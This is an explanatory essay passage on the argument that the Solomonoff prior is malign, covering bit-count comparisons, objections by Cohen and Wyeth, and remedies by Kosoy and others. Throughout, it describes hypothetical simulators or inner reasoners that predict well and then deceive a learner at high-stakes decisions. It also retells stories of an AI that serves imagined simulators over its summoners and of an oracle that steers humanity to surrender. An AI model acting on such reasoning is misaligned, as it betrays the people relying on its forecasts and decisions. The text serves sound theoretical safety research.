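The simulators need an output channel, a part of their world that some short program reads. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. Anyone who could move iron to and from the Moon would control what it prints. This program is too complicated to have much weight in the prior, but people who understood their own physics could look for simpler channels.

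Christiano later retold the argument as a story, in comments on Michael Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). A very old civilization discovers that a Turing machine with only 22 states could produce its entire physics. It takes this as a hint that it may exist in the imagination of somebody thinking about that machine. It simulates the histories of many other civilizations to learn which would use such a machine as their reference machine, and for what decisions. Then it writes those civilizations' data wherever a short program might read it, such as in the highest-energy events in its universe or in the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter, but it never finds out whether any of this worked.

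### Which bits decide the result

The bit counts in this table are invented.

| | Ordinary world | Simulators' world |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 300 | 200 |
| Where to read the data | 400 | 100 |
| Simulators try, and use that channel | 0 | 50 |
| Choice of this learner's data | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 700 | 600 |

The third row means that only a 2^(−50) share of such worlds contain simulators who make the attempt and choose the right channel. The fourth row means that the simulators have many learners to imitate, so this learner's data get only a 2^(−250) share of their output. With these numbers, the odds are 2^100 to 1 that the data come from simulators.

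The fourth row decides the result. Specifying this learner's camera among everything in every computable universe takes 700 bits. The simulators choose the same data from a much shorter list, because they ignore data that nobody uses for an important decision. In the table, the shorter list saves 450 bits, and the other three rows add 350. If it saved only 300 bits, the fourth row would be 400 and the simulators' total 750, and the odds would be 2^50 to 1 in favour of the ordinary world.

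Xu estimates that Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule, takes about 6 bytes to program in the most suitable language. Xu allows 8 more bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for an output channel, which makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Nobody has shown that so small a pattern would produce intelligent life, and Xu's range for the total is 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, Xu suggests that it might take a megabyte or more to describe a learner who is using a particular version of M for an important decision.

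The simulators also have to reproduce the learner's data, which makes the megabyte less decisive than it looks. Simulation hypotheses dominate only if knowing what to look for saves the simulators more than their 128 bits. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that suits the simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these save only 30 to 40 bits. Most of the saving would have to come from elsewhere, such as ignoring the places where nobody is predicting anything.

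### How this differs from Bostrom's simulation argument

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if civilizations commonly run many simulations of people like us, then most people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we probably do too. His argument gives every observer the same weight, whereas the Solomonoff prior M weights observers by how easy they are to locate.

Suppose a universe has 2^70 planet-sized places, so a pointer to one of them takes about 70 bits. If one of these places contains a copy of the learner's planet, the copy's pointer has weight 2^(−70). If the inhabitants build 2^40 copies, or about a trillion, the combined weight of the pointers rises to 2^(−30). But if the universe is also 2^40 times larger, each pointer takes 110 bits, and the trillion copies together weigh no more than the single copy did. Bostrom's count would still favour the copies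 by a trillion to one. Under M, a landmark like the iron arrow could also make a single copy outweigh all the others.

Bostrom's simulators can have any motive, including curiosity, whereas Christiano's must want to influence M. Christiano's argument also doesn't require anyone to run a simulation in reality. M is a mathematical sum over all programs, and it includes the simulators' program whether or not a computer ever runs it.

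### Would simulators try, and could they succeed?

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) lists what the argument requires of the simulators. Wyeth calls the learner's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligence must evolve there. If Adversaria's program had to contain an explicit description of intelligence, a program could use that description to find the learner directly. Intelligence probably also has to evolve early, because a pointer to a very late time may take many bits. Some late times have short descriptions, though. A program could also wait for an agreed signal that never occurs naturally, which would give the simulators as long as they needed.

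One objection to Premise 2 is that simulators with opposite aims would cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls so quickly with complexity that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Even 100 equally powerful groups could share the influence if each acted with 1% probability. Wyeth doubts that they could coordinate so easily, since they would have to reason about one another without being able to compute M.

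Another objection is that simulating other universes uses computing power that the simulators could use for things they value. Christiano suggests that they could run the simulations with a probability of 1%, which would cut the expected computing power by 99% and their weight by only about 7 bits. Cohen objects that this reduces the benefit as well, just as somebody who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes has no reason to pay $1 for a 1% chance of getting them. But Christiano points out that influence isn't proportional to weight. Simulators with 1,000 times the weight of the ordinary world control 99.9% of the forecast, and they still control 99.8% if they halve their weight.

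The simulators also gain nothing unless the learner acts on its forecasts, so a learner might remove their incentive by adopting a decision theory that rules out rewarding manipulation. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter replied that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before any decision theory can recommend an action. An agent with a corrupted prior would believe, for example, that most of its options lead to disaster, without noticing any manipulators. A pure predictor doesn't choose actions, so a decision theory can't protect its forecasts.

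A more promising idea is to weigh each possibility by how much depends on the decision. If an agent is 99% sure that it is in a simulation where its choice matters only a millionth as much as in the real world, the real world should still count about 10,000 times as much. But the odds in favour of M could be 2^100 to 1, and then the real world would count more only if the stakes there were over 2^100 times as high. Christiano favours this kind of approach but points out that the agent has to know what it values. If it learns its goals by predicting what a human wants, the simulators can corrupt those predictions instead.

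Christiano's own account has a similar weakness. The simulators have a reason to act only if their choices are suitably connected to what the learner will conclude about them. If few civilizations reason this way, the simulation hypotheses lose some bits of their advantage in the prior, and if none do, the argument fails.

Premise 3 seems to conflict with the incomputability of M, since nobody in a computable universe can calculate M's forecasts or simulate someone who does. But the simulators may only need to know that the learner favours short programs and what data it receives, which by assumption come from a computable source. It is much harder for them to work out the effects of a learner whose hypotheses include the simulators themselves. Simulating that learner exactly would lead to the same regress as two agents simulating each other, so the simulators would have to rely on general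 reasoning, and no one has shown how accurate that could be.

Learners could make themselves harder to target by choosing their reference machine based on precise details of their own history. Xu suggests that simulators would then have to reproduce that history to know which learners were worth targeting. Without this knowledge, they would lose the 20 to 30 bits that Xu expects them to save by targeting suitable reference machines.

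Most of these objections make the simulators' program less likely without excluding it. If only one suitable civilization in a million tries, the simulators lose about 20 bits. Whether this matters depends on how large their lead was.

### Finding the simulators' output

Cohen, who helped to design the agent Mentee, argues that the simulators can't know how to affect the output. The reference machine only writes on its output tape, so nothing on that tape affects the simulated world or gives its inhabitants any evidence. For every machine that prints 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine prints 0 in the same situation. In Cohen's example, a machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could print 0, print 1 or do nothing. There are 3^80 combinations, so guessing the right one takes about 127 bits, however intelligent the simulators are.

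Christiano replies that the ordinary hypothesis has the same problem, because the programs that read the learner's camera are also a tiny fraction of all the programs that simulate the learner's world. If swapping 0 and 1 halves the simulators' chances, it halves the camera's too. Nobody designed the camera with such programs in mind, whereas simulators can choose the channels that the most programs would read, and use many at once. They could even build a quadrillion cameras. Christiano notes that the real camera has the advantage of appearing earlier in history, in a world with fewer interesting things for a program to find, but he thinks these effects are small.

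This answers the objection about ignorance, but Cohen has a better one. The simulators' advantage comes from ignoring unimportant data, and a short program could do that directly. It would pick out data that matter to somebody's decisions, with the same relative weights as in M. This program would contain no simulators and would have no reason to lie. Cohen estimates the costs in bits:

| Step | Through simulators | Directly |
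|---|---|---|
| Beings with goals evolve | 18 | – |
| The machine hasn't printed anything yet | 18 | – |
| They guess how to control its output | 40 | – |
| They decide to copy important data | 15 | – |
| They decide to deceive at the right time | 5 | – |
| Select important data | – | 30 |
| Total | 96 | 30 |

The direct program is 66 bits shorter, so on these estimates the simulators would have almost no influence. In the table of invented figures, a 30-bit selection rule would shorten an honest hypothesis from 700 bits to 280, well below the simulators' 600.

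Christiano thinks this comparison unfairly favours the direct program. If one program can search many worlds for important data, another can search for signals that somebody deliberately made easy to find, and the second search may be simpler. Cohen agreed that such a search would save the simulators many bits, and first guessed that the two searches are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Cohen had also assigned 20 bits to the last two steps for the simulators, and Christiano was surprised by the implication that only one civilization in a million would try.

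They disagree about the lengths of programs that nobody has written. Cohen estimates 18 to 150 bits for controlling the output and 18 to 100 bits for the direct program, so his own estimates allow either result. Premise 4 therefore remains unproven. Proving it would require showing that the simulators' program is shorter than both a plain description of the learner's camera and every honest way of selecting important data.

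### The cost of a false prediction

A program explicitly written to predict correctly for a million steps and then give false predictions is usually longer than one that always predicts correctly. But Xu points out that the simulators' program contains no such instruction. It contains simple laws, and the deception follows from what the beings who evolve under those laws want.

M's regret bound limits the damage the simulators can do. If the ordinary hypothesis takes 700 bits, they can cause at most about 700 bits of extra loss. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, concludes in a review of Xu's post that enough data will remove the simulators' influence in any computable world. A user could therefore train M on a lot of data before asking it anything important. Wentworth adds that the guarantee fails if M's forecasts affect the data, since the data may then have no computable source.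 In that case, he considers the simulators a symptom of a problem M already had.

Christiano replies that the simulators can wait for a decision where the learner gets no feedback, or gets it too late to recover. Until then they predict as well as the honest hypothesis, so more data don't reduce their weight. The regret bound also measures every error in bits, regardless of its consequences. An error that causes a user to hand over control of a country might reduce the simulators' weight no more than an error about the weather.

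The simulators can lie more than once. Suppose they have a lead of 100 bits, and at some decision they put 1023/1024 of their weight on a falsehood and the rest on the truth. M then gives the falsehood a probability of about 99.9%. Once the learner observes the truth, the simulators keep 1/1024 of their weight, so their lead falls by 10 bits. They can therefore deceive the learner about ten times before losing their lead.

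Cohen suggests that beings who thought somebody was running their world to make predictions would be afraid to lie, because a false output might end the simulation. Most of them would therefore prefer to carry on as usual. On Christiano's account, nobody needs to be running their world, so a false output wouldn't end it. Simulators who shared Cohen's view would still avoid lying, though, and Cohen's 5 bits for the decision to deceive allow for this.

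### Why Wyeth partly changed his mind

Wyeth used to think the argument failed. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025), he objected that belief in simulators "seems like a pure complexity penalty", since Predictoria's own physics already explains the data. He also thought M's inference was sound. If M assigns a high probability to the learner being in a simulation, perhaps the learner should believe it, and nobody has deceived the learner.

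The cryptographer Wei Dai answered the first point by comparing the programs. Suppose Predictoria and Adversaria have the same laws and different starting conditions, and Adversaria's inhabitants build full-sized copies of the learner's planet, with hidden machines that can intervene. The lengths are roughly:

- For the real planet: K(laws) + K(Predictoria's start | laws) + K(pointer to the planet)
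- For one copy: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's start | laws) + K(pointer to the copy)

The bar means that the program is given the laws. Neither sum has a term for the simulators, their technology or their plans, because they all develop from the starting conditions, just as life on the real planet does. Each copy therefore has about the same weight as the original, and a trillion copies together have far more. If only one civilization in a thousand made such copies, the hypothesis would lose 10 bits of weight, but it would gain 40 from a trillion copies. This gain depends on the pointers in Adversaria being at least as short as those in Predictoria, so the copies together must occupy a larger share of their universe than the original does of its own.

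Dai adds that the simulators could abandon a copy soon after intervening and use the resources to make a new copy of the undisturbed history. Their weight then wouldn't fall as time passed without an intervention. But this can't continue forever. If the true history is deterministic and has a 700-bit program, dominance implies that the probabilities M assigns to a departure from it at each step sum to at most about 485 over all time. M could assign an intervention a probability of one in a million at each of 485 million steps, but not at every step forever. Wyeth reaches the same conclusion by arguing that moments worth interfering with have short descriptions and become rarer over time. He accepts that the fear of Adversaria could still influence Predictoria for many years.

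Conversations at a conference on agent foundations, especially with the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, changed Wyeth's mind about the second point. M has no built-in assumption that a reasoner inside the world is reading the data. Under M, the data could equally well come from the middle of a star or a cloud of dust. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, so we don't need a special explanation for why our data come from a robot's camera and not from a dust cloud. Under M, that fact takes many bits to specify. Adversaria's inhabitants are interested only in decision makers, so their hypothesis partly explains the fact and gets a higher probability under M, even though the fact needed no explanation.

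Wyeth compares this to someone who reasons that they were unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, and concludes that a thinking creator must have taken a personal interest in them. He used to believe that such an argument would fail under Solomonoff induction, but now thinks M gives it more weight than we should.

However, the simulators' advantage may be small. Adversaria's laws produce beings who spread through their whole universe, so a program that already contains those laws should need few extra bits to specify "intelligence". Specifying intelligence directly therefore can't take many more bits than specifying Adversaria's laws, which limits the advantage. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that M probably isn't malign in practice.

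His original objection would still be right if there were other evidence for simulators. Kosoy's example is a theory about simulators that explains the exact values of physical constants when nothing else can, which would make it reasonable to take the simulators seriously. But such a theory would explain facts that everyone can check, while the malign hypothesis mainly explains why the data come from this particular learner.

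### Which assumptions carry the argument

Kosoy, in a review published with Xu's post, argues that the problem doesn't depend on the details of Solomonoff induction. In her view, three things produce it:

- a preference for simple explanations
- hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations and actions
- enough reasoning ability to work out which simple universes produce intelligent life, and what their inhabitants are likely to want

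She calls the third subject "metacosmology" and illustrates the problem with a story. Wizards summon a superintelligent being, the Holy One, to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws and finds no sign in them of a simulation. But it keeps wondering why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. Simulators would have a reason to choose the point of view of the Holy One, who is about to make an important decision. The being concludes that it lives in their simulation, and sets out to please them instead of the wizards.

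A milkmaid in the same world would have much less reason to believe in these simulators. An AI and the people who rely on it could therefore disagree about whether they live in a simulation, even if they reasoned the same way from the same public facts.

Kosoy's remedy is infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses have no pointer, so the simulators can't gain bits by explaining the learner's point of view. She expects this to remove the malign hypotheses' enormous advantage over the true one, although it doesn't eliminate them. An AI could then use a simple precaution, such as acting only when every hypothesis with a reasonable share of the weight agrees. Christiano doubts that removing the pointer is enough. If a learner considers only hypotheses with more than a billionth of the weight, the true one has to be within about 30 bits of the malign ones, and other advantages, such as the simulators'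 focus on important decisions, might leave it further behind than that.

David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) removes M from the argument. Humanity asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether, in ten years, its president will be happier to have fought a neighbouring alien civilization or to have accepted the aliens' demands. By ordinary reasoning, war has the better prospects. But the oracle thinks it is probably in one of many low-compute simulations that contain only itself and its observations. It concludes that most simulators would favour the aliens' values and would therefore show it a satisfied president only if humanity gave in, so it predicts that the president will be happier if humanity gives in.

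In Matolcsi's story, a farmer whose planet goes to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate a farmer in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle replies that this would be a good point if the farmer existed. Matolcsi thinks the humans' larger mistake was asking the oracle for a probability when they cared about expected value, because their choice matters far more if they are in the real world than if they are in a short simulation.

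Matolcsi's version, like Bostrom's argument, relies on simulated observers outnumbering unsimulated ones. It needs M only in an infinite universe, where there are infinitely many simulated and unsimulated copies of the oracle and the oracle needs some way to weight them. This version avoids the difficulty of computing M because the oracle only has to make reasonable guesses about what simulators would do.

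Kosoy and Matolcsi extend the argument to learners that somebody could build, but the argument is less precise there. Once a reference machine is chosen, M's definition fixes the weight of every program and therefore whether the simulators dominate, even if nobody can calculate the answer. For another learner, the result depends on how it reasons about simulations, which a designer could change. Matolcsi, Christiano and Xu think the problem may not matter for real systems, at least for now. Kosoy considers it a threat to any sufficiently powerful AI whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations.

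### Limits on running time

Programs that simulate whole universes take an enormous number of steps, so one possible remedy is to penalize slow programs. The *speed prior*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, roughly halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles. The next table adds invented running times for the two earlier worlds, along with a third program that predicts the data by a shortcut without simulating any universe.

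| | Length in bits | Steps | Penalty in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators' world | 600 | 10^100 | 332 | 932 |
| Ordinary world | 700 | 10^90 | 299 | 999 |
| Shortcut | 850 | 10^12 | 40 | 890 |

The simulators' world needs ten billion times as many steps as the ordinary one, but the penalty for this is only 33 bits, so it keeps 67 bits of its 100-bit lead. The penalty prevents the simulators from dominating here only because the shortcut, a fast program of similar length that predicts the data equally well, outweighs both slow programs. Without such a program, the simulators would still dominate.

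A strict time limit is more effective against simulated universes. One commenter on Wyeth's post proposed giving equal weight to all programs that are under a certain length and finish within a certain time, and ignoring the rest. The resulting predictor is computable, and its regret is still bounded against every program within the limits. Another commenter objected that such a limit would also exclude our own universe, which takes far too long to simulate. The predictor would then rely on programs that nobody intended as descriptions of reality. One of them might be a capable reasoner with its own goals. It could predict well for years and save its few errors for the decisions that mattered to those goals, which the regret bound allows, just as it does for M.

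Xu reports a related argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that even a preference for fast programs can allow unwanted reasoning. A fast way to classify pictures might be to search for a suitable neural network and then run it. Searching for the fastest possible network could take more time than running it would save. The fastest program overall may therefore use a network that does more computation than necessary, and some of that computation could serve another purpose.

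Time limits weaken the simulators' motive. No computable universe contains a learner that uses M, so the simulators can study only learners with practical methods, which have to favour fast programs. The simulators could still influence M, but no learner they can study uses it. They would have little influence on the predictors that people do use, because those give almost no weight to programs as slow as the simulators' universe. Christiano similarly argues that a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself uses its computing power badly, since it could have used that power to be smarter.

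Kosoy replies that a learner doesn't have to run the simulators to be influenced by them. It can infer what they would probably do, as Matolcsi's oracle does, which may take very little time. A time limit can keep simulated universes out of the hypothesis class, but a fast program can still conclude that it is probably in a simulation and predict accordingly.
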